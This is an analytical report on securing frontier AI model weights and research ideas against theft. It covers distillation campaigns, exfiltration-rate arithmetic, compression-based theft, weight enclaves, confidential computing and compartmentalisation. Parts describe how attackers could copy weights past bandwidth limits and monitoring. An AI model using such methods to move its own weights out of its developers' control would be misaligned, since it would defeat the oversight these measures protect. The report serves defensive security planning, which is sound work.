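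In February 2026, federal prosecutors charged three Silicon Valley engineers with stealing trade secrets from Google and other technology companies and sending some of them to Iran. The allegedly stolen secrets concerned the security of mobile device processors, not AI models, so the case is relevant here mainly for its method. Prosecutors say one defendant photographed a work computer's screen, which leaves no file transfer for monitoring software to detect.

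### Distillation

The largest known effort to copy American models uses distillation, in which a developer sends a model a great many questions, records the answers and trains its own model to produce similar ones. This does not involve breaking into a company's systems. Companies commonly and legitimately distill their own models. The dispute is about developers who distill a competitor's model in violation of its terms of service.

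In February 2026 Anthropic accused three Chinese developers, DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax, of doing this to its Claude models. It counted over 16 million exchanges through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts, with more than 13 million from MiniMax, more than 3.4 million from Moonshot and more than 150,000 from DeepSeek. That averages under 700 exchanges per account, which a busy paying customer could easily reach, so the individual accounts may not have looked suspicious. Anthropic said it found the campaigns by linking accounts through their internet addresses, payment and other request data, and shared infrastructure.

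Outsiders cannot check the attribution because the logs are private. Anthropic also has an interest in the matter, because it competes with these companies and cited the campaigns to argue for export controls on chips. But other companies have made similar complaints. OpenAI told a congressional committee the same month that DeepSeek was still trying to distil its models, and Google reported a campaign of more than 100,000 prompts designed to extract its Gemini model's reasoning.

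The White House has since also accused China of industrial-scale distillation and promised to share intelligence with OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, according to The Next Web's *Ex-Google engineer’s espionage convictions overturned, theft convictions stand*. In September 2026 the FBI, the NSA and the cyber-defence agency CISA issued an advisory that named six Chinese companies. China called the charges groundless. The advisory carries more weight than a competitor's complaint because the agencies can draw on intelligence that companies lack, but no court has tested its claims. A campaign by a Chinese company also does not amount to an operation by the Chinese state, since commercial developers have their own reasons to want a cheap way to improve their products.

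#### How much distillation gives away

Sixteen million exchanges is a small amount of data compared with what goes into training a model. If an average exchange ran to 1,000 tokens (an assumption, since Anthropic did not publish the figure), the total would be 16 billion tokens. Meta trained its Llama 3 models on about 15 trillion, nearly a thousand times as many. A distiller therefore needs a capable model of its own before it starts, along with the chips and engineers to build one. Training on the other company's answers then improves that model in the areas the distiller asked about.

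The improvement from distillation can be large. In January 2025 DeepSeek published an experiment on a mid-sized model from another Chinese company, Alibaba. DeepSeek trained one copy by reinforcement learning, rewarding correct answers, and another on about 800,000 examples, most of them written by its much stronger R1 model. The first copy solved 47 per cent of a set of competition mathematics problems, and the second solved 72.6 per cent. DeepSeek used a twentieth as many examples as the exchanges Anthropic counted. However, it was distilling its own model and could use R1's full written reasoning. Several American companies hide their models' reasoning from customers or show only a summary.

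Distillation looked less effective in an earlier experiment, in which Gudibande and colleagues trained open models on ChatGPT's answers (*The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs*, 2023). Human judges at first rated the results about as highly as ChatGPT's own. Closer tests showed that the models had picked up ChatGPT's confident style but had improved little on tasks that the training examples did not cover. The two findings are compatible because distillation works well for a skill that the examples demonstrate thoroughly, especially if the student model is already strong, but poorly for copying everything a model knows.

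A thief with the weights has none of these difficulties. He gets all the model's abilities at once, including those he would not have thought to ask about, and can train it further. He can also distil from it without account limits, using the probabilities it assigns to every possible next word, which contain far more information than the one word a customer sees. And he can take a model that its developer has not released, which outsiders cannot distil because only the developer's staff can use it. Aschenbrenner's worst case is the theft of an automated AI researcher just before its developer puts it to use.

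For the same reason, super-security would barely affect distillation. An air gap or a SCIF keeps people away from the model file and the researchers, but a distiller needs only the model's answers, which the company sells. Companies can hinder distillers by checking who their customers are, limiting how much each may ask, looking for coordinated accounts and hiding the model's reasoning. These measures make the product less convenient for honest customers. They also don't stop a determined buyer from going through resellers, so a company can prevent distillation completely only by keeping the model off the market.

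If rivals can learn much of what a released model does within months, super-security would do less for a company that sells its best models. Securing the weights would protect only the rest of the company's lead and anything it has not yet released. Super-security would therefore protect more if the unreleased models were much stronger than those on sale.

### Have foreign services already got in?

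*America's Superintelligence Project*, which the consultancy Gladstone AI published in April 2025, claims that foreign services have almost certainly penetrated every frontier developer. Jeremie and Edouard Harris wrote it from interviews with intelligence and special-operations professionals, AI researchers and data-centre builders, most of them unnamed. These people may know of cases that are still secret, but readers cannot tell how many had seen evidence of a penetration and how many were inferring one from weak defences and a capable adversary.

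"Penetrated" could mean one infected laptop, an employee who passes on gossip, or lasting access to the servers that hold the weights. RAND's estimates make the claim plausible in the mildest of these senses. A standard state operation (OC4) has a better than 80 per cent chance of making some progress by deceiving the employees of a company with basic protection. Assuming exactly 80 per cent, a service that tried this once at each of five such companies would succeed at all five about a third of the time (0.8⁵ ≈ 0.33). With three independent attempts at each company, the chance of at least one success at every company rises to about 96 per cent. Frontier developers have more than basic protection, which lowers the odds, but the leading services can make many more than three attempts.

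Those figures concern a first foothold, and do not support the much stronger claim that a service has copied the weights.

If a state had stolen frontier weights, outsiders might see almost nothing, because the state would want to keep its access to the developer's network and would run the model on closed government systems. Evidence could still emerge if a developer traced an unexplained outflow of data, if a defector talked, or if American intelligence found the model in use abroad. A foreign company that released a lightly altered copy would also risk exposure, because researchers can compare the structure of two models and the quirks in their answers. Stolen insights would be even harder to recognise, because a Chinese developer that adopted an unpublished American method suspiciously soon might have discovered it independently.

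The public record looks much as it would if no such theft had happened. It shows failed phishing attempts, insiders with commercial motives, and foreign developers paying for answers through thousands of false accounts. The use of false accounts is modest evidence against a theft that benefited those developers, since a company with Claude's weights would have had little need to query Claude 16 million times. It is weaker evidence against a theft by the Chinese state, which might well keep a stolen model from commercial companies to protect its source.

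The lack of a confirmed theft is therefore only weak evidence that none has happened. If someone starts with a 50 per cent estimate that a state has stolen frontier weights, and thinks such a theft would have a 20 per cent chance of becoming public within two years, then two years of silence should lower their estimate only to about 44 per cent. The 20 per cent is illustrative, but a low figure fits what many of RAND's national security experts said, which is that most state attacks never became public.

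The known leaks of model weights became public because the leakers wanted others to have them. In February 2023 Meta offered the weights of its first LLaMA model to approved researchers, and within about a week someone had posted a download link on a public forum. In January 2024 the French developer Mistral confirmed that an employee of one of its customers had leaked a version of an older model. Neither leak is known to have involved a state operation, but both show that weights can spread beyond the people entrusted with them. A spy who had copied the same files would have had good reason not to post them.

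The law also does not guarantee that a developer would disclose a theft. California's SB 53, which took effect in January 2026, requires large frontier AI developers to report certain incidents to the state. The theft of model weights is reportable only if it results in death or bodily injury. An intelligence service that copied a model and used it for research would normally cause neither.

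## How can model weights be kept from being copied out?

Model weights are hard to guard because a developer has to keep them in use. Training a frontier model and running it for customers both take thousands of chips, and every group of chips that runs the model holds a full copy of the weights in its memory. Encryption protects the weights in storage and as they cross a network, but a chip has to decrypt them before it can calculate with them. An intruder who controls the right machine while the model is running may be able to read them.

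Ideas are even harder to guard than weights, which is partly why RAND concentrated on weights. A model's architecture contains much less information than its weights, so an engineer can carry it out in his head. Many more people also need to know it, from researchers looking for improvements to engineers trying to make the model run faster. Thiergart (2025), in *Security*, pointed out that algorithmic secrets can be as short as a couple of lines of code. Nobody can memorise a trillion weights, and a developer can confine the file that holds them to a few guarded places.

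These advantages depend on the developer knowing where every copy is. RAND warns that a thief can take the weights from a less secure copy even if the company's security is otherwise comprehensive. Thiergart, who co-leads the task force behind the SL5 Standard, said in May 2025 that some weights were still on researchers' own hardware and laptops, though she expected companies to increasingly confine them to data centres.

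RAND's experts disagreed about how many people should be authorised to access the weights. Some insisted on cutting the number to the low tens, while others thought such a deep cut was unnecessary, unworkable or unjustified. A restricted interface makes such a cut easier, because staff can do most of their work by sending the model questions and receiving answers, without access to the weights file.

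### What a limit on outgoing data buys

A thief working over a network has to move the file through whatever connection the developer leaves open. If that connection carries only a fixed number of bytes a second, the time needed to copy the model is:

time in seconds = parameters × bits per parameter ÷ (8 × bytes per second)

A model with one trillion parameters, stored at 8 bits (1 byte) each, makes a file of 1 terabyte. Copying it out takes about 17 minutes at 1 gigabyte a second, about 12 days at 1 megabyte a second, and about three years at 10 kilobytes a second. Storing each parameter in 16 bits doubles the file size and all of these times.

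Slowing the copying gives defenders more time to notice a theft, though it doesn't stop the theft by itself. If they have the same chance *p* of noticing on each day, a thief who needs *T* days escapes detection with probability (1 − *p*)^*T*. If *p* is 0.1 per cent, a 12-day copy succeeds about 99 per cent of the time and a three-year copy about 31 per cent. If *p* is 1 per cent, the 12-day copy succeeds 89 per cent of the time and the three-year copy about once in 100,000 attempts. A strict limit therefore helps far more if the company also watches its network well. Even if nobody notices the theft, a model that takes three years to steal will probably be out of date when the last piece arrives.

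The formula assumes the thief moves the file at its full size. In *Aggressive Compression Enables LLM Weight Theft*, Brown, Rivera and colleagues (2026) found that compression can greatly shorten the transfer time, though their experiments were mostly on small open models. A developer therefore needs to set its limit with a wide margin.

Brown and colleagues also tested three defences that alter the weights themselves:

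- They trained a model further to make its weights harder to compress. This raised the compressed size by only 3 to 10 per cent, which is too little to change the outcome of a theft.
- They considered transforming the weights at regular intervals in a way that leaves the model's behaviour unchanged, so that pieces copied at different times do not fit together. They found a way round this for a single layer of a model, though recovering a whole model proved much harder.
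- They hid a code in the weights that records when and where the developer held that copy (a forensic watermark). Adding it to one layer took a tenth of a second, and it survived further training of the ordinary kind. They did not test it against someone deliberately trying to remove it.

They prefer the watermark because it is cheap and works reasonably well. But it helps only after a theft, and only if the developer can examine the stolen copy. It would help if a company or criminal group released the model, but not if an intelligence service kept its copy hidden.

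Other suggestions concern the system around the weights. A developer can restrict uploads to the minimum its legitimate users need, and can limit transfers between machines inside the data centre as well as those leaving it. It can also look for unusual traffic, which should be easier on servers that only answer questions. But demand on these servers rises and falls so sharply that a theft could look like an ordinary increase in use.

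At least one developer already uses limits of this kind. In May 2025 Anthropic said it was limiting the rate of outgoing traffic to take advantage of the weights' large size, and that its systems could block traffic when unusual bandwidth use suggested a theft. It expected the limits to become low enough "over time" to make an undetected theft very difficult even for an attacker deep inside its network, which implies they were not yet that low. To set the limits, the company also had to find out how data was leaving its systems. According to Anthropic's report on these protections, they were meant to stop non-state attackers, so they fall well short of super-security.

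RAND reported a heated debate about such limits. Some of its experts considered them extremely useful and nearly free of side effects, while others thought them both ineffective and ruinous to legitimate work. They may have disagreed partly because they imagined different kinds of work. A connection of 10 kilobytes a second carries about 140 million English words a day, enough to keep more than 1,000 people reading for a full working day. It could easily serve a research team that reads the answers itself. But if each copy of a model writes 50 tokens a second (an illustrative speed), the same connection can carry the output of fewer than 50 copies at once. Compressing the text would raise that number several times over, but a company that had automated its research would want to run many thousands of copies.

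### The weight enclave

Thiergart and colleagues built the SL5 Standard (draft 0.1, March 2026) around a limit of this kind. An air gap separates the developer's whole research network from the outside world. Inside that network, isolated areas called weight enclaves hold the protected models. Any work that needs direct access to the weights, including training, running, fine-tuning and studying the internal workings of a model, happens in the enclaves. All other work happens in the wider network.

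An enclave runs only software that the company has tested and then cryptographically signed, so its machines can reject any program altered after approval. The draft also forbids interactive coding inside the enclave. A researcher cannot type a command, look at the result and try another, because each new piece of code must first be tested and signed.

This would be a serious burden, since much of machine-learning research consists of trying things quickly. Thiergart and colleagues would reduce it by keeping most experiments out of the enclave. A protected model can write an experiment's code inside the enclave, and the experiment then runs in a confined environment in the wider network, without the full human review that enclave code needs. This would help people who study a model's internal workings less, because they study the weights themselves.

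Hardware enforces the limit on outgoing data, so an intruder who has taken over every program in the enclave still cannot raise it. The limit holds even if the other defences fail and nobody notices. Under the draft, each company chooses a rate at which copying its models would take unacceptably long, and the exact thresholds remain an open question. The method works only while the models are much larger than the data that has to leave for legitimate reasons. If that stops being true, the company needs other controls.

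Thiergart and colleagues suggest several ways to stay under the limit. A company can move the systems that use the most data into the enclave, combine results before sending them out, or remove the model's intermediate reasoning from its answers. The protected model can also send out only a high-level plan, which a less capable model in the wider network carries out. These measures would help a company with many thousands of automated researchers, but staff outside the enclave would see less of what the model had done. Any system that checks the model's reasoning for signs of misbehaviour would therefore have to run inside the enclave.

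### Training across several sites

Each enclave has to fit inside a single facility, and the draft forbids any direct network connection between enclaves. To move more data than the limit allows, a company has to carry it on encrypted drives.

That is manageable for delivering a finished model to a second site, but training one model at several sites is much harder. Each site uses its own share of the data to calculate how the weights should change, and the sites have to combine their results before they continue. A full set of changes is about as large as the model itself, so for a one-trillion-parameter model at 8 bits per parameter, each exchange is about a terabyte. Through a connection limited to 1 megabyte a second, one exchange would take 12 days.

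A courier carrying a terabyte a day on a drive is faster, averaging nearly 12 megabytes a second. But the sites would then combine their results only about 100 times in a 100-day run, whereas conventional training does so many thousands of times. Thiergart and colleagues accept that their rule may make training across several sites infeasible. They offer one speculative alternative, in which the sites train the model by reinforcement learning and exchange their changes to it once a day on physical media. Reinforcement learning is a sensible candidate because each site can spend much of its time having the model attempt tasks and grading the results, which requires little contact with the other sites.

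The rule reflects doubt that anyone can secure a long-distance connection against a leading intelligence service. For less sensitive links between sites in the wider network, the draft accepts two encryption devices in series, from different suppliers, so that a flaw in one does not expose the traffic. It treats the security of such links as an open question and requests evidence. Even if encryption stops anyone from reading the traffic along the route, a fast link would give an intruder inside the enclave a quick way to move the weights to another site. Until someone resolves both problems, a developer that wants SL5 protection for its largest training runs has a strong reason to put all the chips in one place.

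### Keeping the weights unreadable outside the chip

An enclave still contains ordinary computers. Each AI chip sits in a host machine whose main processor loads data and starts programs, and an intruder who controls the host can normally read whatever passes through it. Confidential computing is meant to keep the weights safe even then. In the form that Thiergart and colleagues require, it works roughly as follows:

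1. The manufacturer builds a secret key into each chip. The key identifies the chip, and the host cannot read it.
2. When the chip starts up, it checks that its internal software carries the manufacturer's signature, and records what it has loaded.
3. The chip signs this record and sends it to the system that controls the weights. That system can then confirm that it is dealing with a genuine chip running approved software, a check called remote attestation.
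4. The weights travel through the host in encrypted form. The chip blocks the host's access to the relevant part of its memory, and only then decrypts them.
5. The chip runs the model, using only signed code, and encrypts everything it sends to neighbouring chips.
6. Before the host regains access to the memory, the chip encrypts the results.

Confidential computing makes the weights readable only inside the chip, so a thief who copies them from the host gets encrypted data. It was one of two points on which RAND's experts overwhelmingly agreed in 2024. They considered it the natural next step for protecting weights, feasible in the near term but not yet ready for production.

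Chips on sale in 2026 do not fully meet the draft's requirements. Nvidia's Blackwell chips rely on a protected area in the host's main processor to isolate memory and check code, according to Thiergart and colleagues. An attacker who breaks into that area could undermine the AI chip too. The draft requires the AI chip to control both functions itself, whatever happens to the host.

The manufacturers' threat models also exclude physical attacks, so these chips may not withstand attack in the kind of laboratory that a leading intelligence service has. Because the weights must be unencrypted inside the chip during a calculation, the draft calls for tamper protection around the computing cores and memory, possibly including a mechanism that erases the secrets when it detects interference.

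A third gap is that operations in approved software, though harmless one at a time, might leak data when a compromised host runs them in a particular order. Current products have no defence against this. Thiergart and colleagues point to Ascend-CC, a research design from 2024 that removes the host processor from the set of trusted components and checks that tasks run in an approved sequence. The alternative is to combine many operations into larger blocks and verify that none of the blocks can leak data, alone or together. A developer could do that without the chip manufacturer's help, but it would make the developer's software more complicated. Thiergart and colleagues do not assume in their draft that either approach will work for every task an enclave performs.

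Hardware features take years to design, so a company that discovers in 2028 that it needs them will be too late to influence the chips sold that year. The task force wants developers to be able to reach SL5 by 2028 or 2029, but it also leaves open whether suitable chips will exist by then.

Deployment has also been slow. Gekker, Steratore and colleagues (2026) report in *AI Security Priorities* that Microsoft is working with OpenAI, and Amazon with Anthropic, to bring confidential computing to the systems that answer customers, but they still see a substantial gap between demonstrations and production. The industry has no common way to check attestations from different manufacturers' hardware, and managing the encryption keys for a large fleet is difficult. Most of the work is on protecting finished models while they run, although training systems hold equally sensitive material. Preventing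 intruders from inspecting a protected area also makes it hard for the company's own security team to inspect it after an incident.

Even a chip without these gaps would leak some information, such as how long it takes to answer. RAND's benchmark for SL5 therefore requires every answer to take the same time, and requires measures such as added noise to mask other signals. It also requires eight independent layers of security, twice as many as SL4, because a leading intelligence service may know of enough unpublished flaws to break through several layers at once. On that view, developers still need an enclave, which confidential computing strengthens.

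### Sealed modules for the weights

A more radical proposal would eliminate the general-purpose host. Banks and other organisations already keep cryptographic keys in hardware security modules, sealed devices that use a key on request but never reveal it. In 2024, RAND recommended developing something similar for AI. Gekker and colleagues describe such a device in more detail and call it a "secure weight module". It would store a model's weights and run the model inside a tamper-resistant enclosure. Anyone outside could do little more than send it questions and receive answers.

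In one proposed design, the chip keeps the weights in a memory that the developer can write to only once. A separate memory holds the questions, answers and intermediate results. Fixed pathways connect the two so that the chip can calculate with the weights but cannot copy them into the second memory. The chip has no general-purpose commands that an intruder could use for copying, and an independent monitor raises an alarm if the chip does anything outside its permitted operations.

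The argument for the module is that it is simpler than confidential computing, which depends on dozens of components, and a flaw in any one of them can expose the weights. A single-purpose device has far fewer places for such a flaw. Engineers might also be able to prove mathematically that it has certain security properties, which is probably impractical for a commercial processor with billions of transistors.

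Nobody has built a security module for a frontier model. Existing modules contain fairly simple circuits, whereas this one would need the equivalent of a full AI chip inside the seal. Gekker and colleagues cite estimates from leading firms that tamper resistance against state-level attackers will take 18 months to four years to develop, and they think the complete module is several years from production. They also want it to reduce performance by less than about 10 per cent. These are targets and forecasts, so they are weak evidence that the module will arrive in time for the models Aschenbrenner worries about.

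The module would also solve only part of the problem. The version Gekker and colleagues describe runs finished models, so a company would still need enclaves for training and for research on the weights. The model's answers would still reveal something about it, so distillation would remain possible. Cryptographers spent decades working out how a security module can use a key without revealing it, and Gekker and colleagues say no equivalent body of research yet exists for AI models.

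### Serving customers

All of these measures are easiest to apply to a model that stays inside the company. A commercial service has to answer questions from the internet at all hours, usually from many data centres. RAND said this need for availability limits how far a developer can isolate its models. Its SL5 benchmark requires weights to be kept on a completely isolated network "except for production use", and RAND called for more research into how a company could serve customers at that level of security.

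The volume of answers also weakens the limit on outgoing data. Brown and colleagues assume a service with 100 million daily users, each of whom receives about ten pages of text a day. That comes to about 3 terabytes a day, three times the size of the one-terabyte model. If each user also receives one image, the total rises about fiftyfold. A limit high enough for the service's legitimate traffic would therefore leave room for many copies of the model, and the developer would have to rely on inspecting what the traffic contains.

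Dividing the service among separate groups of machines would slow an intruder down. If 100 groups each handle a hundredth of the text, each needs to send only about 30 gigabytes a day. An intruder confined to one group would then need about a month to copy a terabyte, even if he could use the group's entire allowance. Brown and colleagues also suggest separating the machines that hold a language model's weights from those that produce images, speech or video, so that the connection out of the machines with the weights only has to be large enough for text. But every group holds its own copy of the model, so each division creates another place to defend, and an intruder in several groups could copy the weights faster.

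AI companies commonly run their models on cloud providers' machines, and Gekker and colleagues expect confidential computing to let them also use customers' servers and internet providers' equipment. With confidential computing, a developer does not have to trust the hardware owner's staff or software. However, the owner also has physical possession of the chips, and vendors do not claim that their commercial products resist physical attack. Relying on confidential computing to put weights on more outside hardware could therefore leave them more exposed to theft by a state than keeping them in a few well-guarded buildings would.

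In May 2025 Thiergart listed as an unsolved problem whether a company could still run models at SL5, or whether "it is all just closed at that point". The draft standard of March 2026 avoids the hardest part of that question. It lets the company's own staff and systems use a protected model, but allows nothing on the network that the public can reach. RAND's more recent design for highly isolated inference data centres does not suit most commercial uses, so it does not solve the problem either.

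For now, a developer could keep its strongest model in an enclave and sell access to a weaker one under lighter protection. Thiergart and colleagues expect developers to give up less by doing this as AI research becomes automated, because a company would then earn more by using a frontier model for its own research than by selling access to it. If they are wrong, or if the change comes late, a company that adopts SL5 for its best model loses the income from selling access to it, while competitors with weaker security keep theirs.

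## Can research ideas be kept secret?

Secrecy can probably delay rivals for months, and sometimes longer, but it is unlikely to keep an important idea from them for good. A secure enclave for model weights does little to protect ideas, since most researchers work outside it and an idea can be small enough to pass through any limit on outgoing data. A developer has to restrict who knows what, which slows its own research. Whether the delay is worth the slowdown depends on how valuable the idea is and how soon a rival would have found it anyway.

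### What an insight is worth

Aschenbrenner extended a historical trend to estimate that secrets could be worth 10 to 100 times more computing power. RAND's figure of a halving every eight months comes from the same trend. *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models* (Ho et al., 2024) estimates that efficiency rose about 22,000-fold between 2012 and 2023. Two newer MIT studies give reasons to expect less from secrets.

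Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, tried to trace the gain to particular ideas. They trained small language models with and without well-known improvements, and found that together these cut the computing needed by less than a factor of ten. Other ideas from the literature accounted for less than another factor of ten. Most of the rest came from two changes whose benefits grow with the size of the training run. One was the transformer, the network design behind today's language models, which Google researchers published in 2017. The other was a better balance between model size and training data, which DeepMind published in 2022.

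Gundlach and colleagues extrapolated to the computing budgets of 2023 and accounted for a 3,360-fold gain. The two changes supplied 88 per cent of it, measured on a logarithmic scale. This is a long extrapolation, since their own models had at most 29 million parameters. But if they are right, the most valuable ideas of that period were published openly. A thief with few chips would also gain less than the 3,360-fold figure suggests, because the largest gains appear only in large training runs.

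Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson (2026), in *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?*, looked for advantages that belong to a single company. They compared 809 models released between October 2022 and March 2025, and separated the effects of computing power, progress shared across the field, and each company's own efficiency. At the frontier, computing power explained 80 to 90 per cent of the differences in performance on a broad test of knowledge and reasoning. The computing power used for the best model grew nearly 5,000-fold over the period, while shared progress was equivalent to a 7.5-fold increase.

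Some companies did have a large advantage of their own. Microsoft used computing about 60 times more efficiently than small developers, a figure within Aschenbrenner's range. But such advantages mattered mainly for small, cheap models. The 60-fold estimate also reflects good data and the use of larger models as teachers, as well as ideas.

The same method gives DeepSeek only 2.3 times the efficiency of small developers. This is surprising because Brass-Gershovich and colleagues use DeepSeek as an example of how good algorithms can make up for a shortage of chips. DeepSeek matched leading American models on several tests with about a tenth of the computing power. They also point out that its published cost of $5.6 million covers only the final training run, and that analysts estimate its total hardware spending at well above $500 million.

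Neither MIT study can measure the value of an idea that makes something possible for the first time. In *Situational Awareness*, Aschenbrenner expected developers to run out of text to train on, after which a rival without a new method would be stuck, however many chips it had. The MIT data end in March 2025, so they cover only the start of developers' heavy reliance on reinforcement learning, one of the methods he had in mind.

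### An idea in a sentence and an idea in a codebase

According to Brass-Gershovich and colleagues, how easily an insight leaks depends on its size, how many people need it, where it is stored, and how much outsiders can infer from the product. They say its value to a thief depends on whether it works in other systems and how long it stays useful.

DeepMind's 2022 finding can be stated in one sentence: a developer with more computing power should increase the size of the model and the amount of training data in equal proportion. OpenAI's earlier rule favoured model size over data. For 100 times the computing power, it gave a model about 29 times larger (100^0.73) and about 3.5 times the data (100^0.27), whereas DeepMind's rule gives ten times as much of each (100^0.5). Gundlach and colleagues estimate that the correction was worth a factor of 3.7 at 2023 budgets.

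DeepMind could have kept this rule secret only while few people knew it and no rival repeated the experiment behind it. Everyone who plans a training run has to know the rule, and any of them could have passed it on in conversation. Outsiders could have worked it out if the company had disclosed the sizes of its models and their training data. A rival with enough chips could also have found it by training several hundred models of different sizes, as DeepMind did.

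No engineer can memorise a complete training system with 50,000 lines of code, and customers cannot see it in a model's answers, but it is still a small file. At 40 characters a line, it takes up 2 megabytes. A connection limited to 10 kilobytes a second would take three years to send a one-terabyte model but just over three minutes to send the code. The company can keep the code in a central store, record who opens it, and give engineers only the parts they work on. A stolen copy also becomes outdated as the engineers change the original, and it may depend on the company's own chips.

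A secret that can be given away in conversation is much harder to keep when more people know it. Suppose, for illustration, that each person independently has a one-in-a-thousand chance of revealing it in a given year. A group of 40 would keep the secret for the year about 96 per cent of the time, and a group of 2,000 only about 14 per cent. Aschenbrenner thinks insights can be defended because only dozens of people need the details of a given breakthrough, even if more need the general idea. That is a good answer for a codebase, but in the case of DeepMind's rule the general idea is the secret.

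### How insights leak

For the 2026 RAND study, Brass-Gershovich and colleagues consulted 20 experts. Ten attended a two-day workshop in San Francisco in May 2025, and ten contributed separately. The experts judged whether each method of attack was feasible for each class of attacker, and RAND combined their yes-or-no answers into scores from 1 to 5. The appendix cited for the full scores does not contain them, so outsiders cannot see how much the experts disagreed about any one method. Most of the experts came from security. Only one was listed as an expert in AI research, although researchers would bear much of the burden of secrecy.

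RAND's list has 44 methods, 38 of them carried over from its earlier report on weights. The six new ones are:

- watching or listening from outside the building
- recording with devices planted inside it
- reading a screen over someone's shoulder
- drawing information out of researchers in apparently innocent conversation (elicitation)
- learning from former employees
- corrupting a model's training data so that the model later leaks insights.

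Most of these methods would be useless for copying terabytes, but they are good enough for a diagram or a few lines of code.

The experts considered several methods feasible for every attacker, even the amateurs at OC1. These include using exposed passwords, exploiting badly configured systems, deceiving employees, learning from former staff and tampering with open-source software. These methods succeed mainly because the defender is careless, so a company could lose an important idea without any intelligence service making much effort. The experts also worried about staff who talk too freely at conferences and social events. AI researchers are used to open discussion and may not know which details their employer considers secret.

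Research ideas can also leak through AI tools. A coding assistant that can search a company's entire codebase may show one team's methods to someone on another team who isn't allowed to see them. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues cite a 2025 demonstration in which researchers used a flaw in GitHub's Copilot Chat to extract code and passwords from private projects.

### The five insight security levels

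The insight security levels, ISL1 to ISL5, correspond to the five classes of attacker. Each level includes all the measures from the levels below it and assumes that the company also protects its weights.

| Level | Main additions | Effect on daily work |
|---|---|---|
| ISL1 | Monitoring of important devices and networks; private copies of models for internal tests | Very small |
| ISL2 | Sharing only with teams that need to know; encrypted devices; security training; exit procedures for departing staff | Small |
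| ISL3 | Formal compartments with codewords, membership lists and separate confidentiality agreements; labelled documents; software that looks for leaks and unusual behaviour; no personal devices for research | Noticeable |
| ISL4 | Separate encryption keys for each compartment; two-person access to the most sensitive insights; isolated networks; no AI coding assistants hosted elsewhere; review of publications and travel | Likely to change how the company operates |
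| ISL5 | No one working in two of the top compartments; hand-carried transfers between them; separate suppliers; no work on insights, or talk about them, outside approved places | Severe, with no exceptions even when systems fail |

Brass-Gershovich and colleagues think that many developers may already meet ISL1 and ISL2, and that security-conscious defence contractors work under rules similar to ISL3. The top two levels might require government help. They do not recommend a level for any particular company, but they write that a developer might reasonably choose SL4 for its weights and only ISL2 for its insights if it thinks the weights are the more likely target. Aschenbrenner would put protecting insights ahead of protecting weights.

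The experts largely agreed about the lower levels, the danger from insiders and the need to divide up knowledge. They disagreed about physical measures such as soundproofing and shielding against emanations. Some experts from commercial cybersecurity doubted that these were necessary or worth the money, while most of those from intelligence considered them essential against a state. The intelligence specialists may know of attacks the others have never seen, but they are also used to employers who worry less about cost.

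The measures that would slow research were the most controversial. Supporters and opponents of strict measures largely agreed that these would improve security but be expensive. They disagreed about whether the insights were worth protecting at that expense, which RAND does not try to settle.

### What compartmentalisation costs researchers

Compartmentalisation means giving each person only the knowledge their job requires. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues illustrate it with an invented researcher, Dr Chen, who chooses training data. She needs to know how well another team's secret training recipe works with different mixtures of data.

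In a company without compartments, a colleague pastes the whole recipe into a chat channel that dozens of people can read. At ISL2, Chen's manager asks the other team's leader, who sends a summary. At ISL3, someone on that team writes a summary that leaves out the methods, and the monitoring system raises an alert because the two teams have never exchanged material before. At ISL4, two people must approve the request, and the summary carries a hidden mark that would identify Chen's copy if it leaked. At ISL5, Chen does not know who works on the recipe. An administrator passes on her question, two researchers write the answer, a security officer reviews it, and she receives it on a drive controlled by two people.

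In the first case, an intruder who takes over one account gets the recipe, whereas from ISL3 upwards even an intruder who controls every computer on Chen's team gets only a summary. But Chen cannot read the recipe and notice a possibility that its inventors missed, and every follow-up question has to go through the same process. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues acknowledge that AI researchers often need to combine ideas from several areas, but do not estimate how much slower the work would become.

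### Recruitment and the trading firms

Researchers who resign take their knowledge with them. In *Situational Awareness*, Aschenbrenner warned that a Chinese developer could offer $100 million to someone who knew all the secrets. He had also heard from friends that ByteDance, the Chinese owner of TikTok, had emailed nearly everyone named on Google's Gemini paper and offered them senior jobs. Offers of $100 million are now plausible. In June 2025 OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said that Meta had offered members of his staff signing bonuses of that size, though Meta disputed his description of the offers.

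Confidentiality agreements forbid former employees from sharing secrets, but a company will often struggle to prove that a rival's improvement came from a recruit's memory. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues note that the recruit may not realise a piece of knowledge was secret. California also voids most agreements that would stop someone from joining a competitor.

In reply, Aschenbrenner points to secretive trading firms, though his only evidence is what several unnamed people told him. Two months before he published, Jane Street, the firm he names, had gone to court, accusing two former traders of taking a secret trading strategy to a rival, Millennium. Its lawyers disclosed at a hearing that the strategy had earned about $1 billion in 2023. Millennium and the traders denied wrongdoing, and the parties settled in December 2024.

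Such firms have stayed profitable for many years, so one disputed loss does not refute the precedent. But they defend against competitors, who mostly have to stay within the law, and many can pay departing staff to stay out of the industry for months. Their record suggests that a company can keep ideas from commercial rivals for a while, but it doesn't show that the same methods would stop an intelligence service.

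### Fermi's graphite

The second precedent comes from the race for the atomic bomb. The reactors physicists were planning needed a moderator, a material that slows neutrons without absorbing too many. In 1940 Enrico Fermi's measurements at Columbia University suggested that graphite would work, and his colleague Leo Szilard persuaded him not to publish them. In January 1941 the German physicist Walther Bothe concluded that graphite absorbed too many neutrons, and the German project turned to heavy water, which was scarce. According to *Situational Awareness*, Fermi's results would have exposed an error by Bothe, so keeping them secret helped doom the German bomb project.

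Park, Herzele and Koeth (2024), in *Myths of Nuclear Graphite in World War II, with Original Translations*, reject much of this account. They translated the German reports and recalculated both sides' measurements with modern data. Bothe did overestimate how readily pure carbon absorbs neutrons, at 7.5 millibarns against a modern value of 3.15. But he was right that the graphite available to him was unsuitable. It contained too much boron, which another German physicist, Wilhelm Hanle, discovered a few months later. When the German army reviewed the project in February 1942, it knew about the impurity and considered purer carbon practically impossible to produce.

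The Americans had the same problem and came close to giving up on graphite. They solved it with an exceptionally pure petroleum coke from Pennsylvania, hotter furnaces and the highest wartime priority for materials. Germany's imports of American petroleum coke had stopped in January 1940, and its steelmakers needed the coke it had.

Publication might still have helped the Germans. Fermi's figure of April 1940 was 3.0 millibarns, close to the modern value, although Park and colleagues think he got it by mistake. Publishing it would have given Bothe a reason to suspect his sample a year before the army's decision, and perhaps to look for cleaner graphite while the army still supported the project. But Werner Heisenberg, one of the project's leading physicists, had already predicted the same value from theory, and the Germans would still have lacked the coke they needed.

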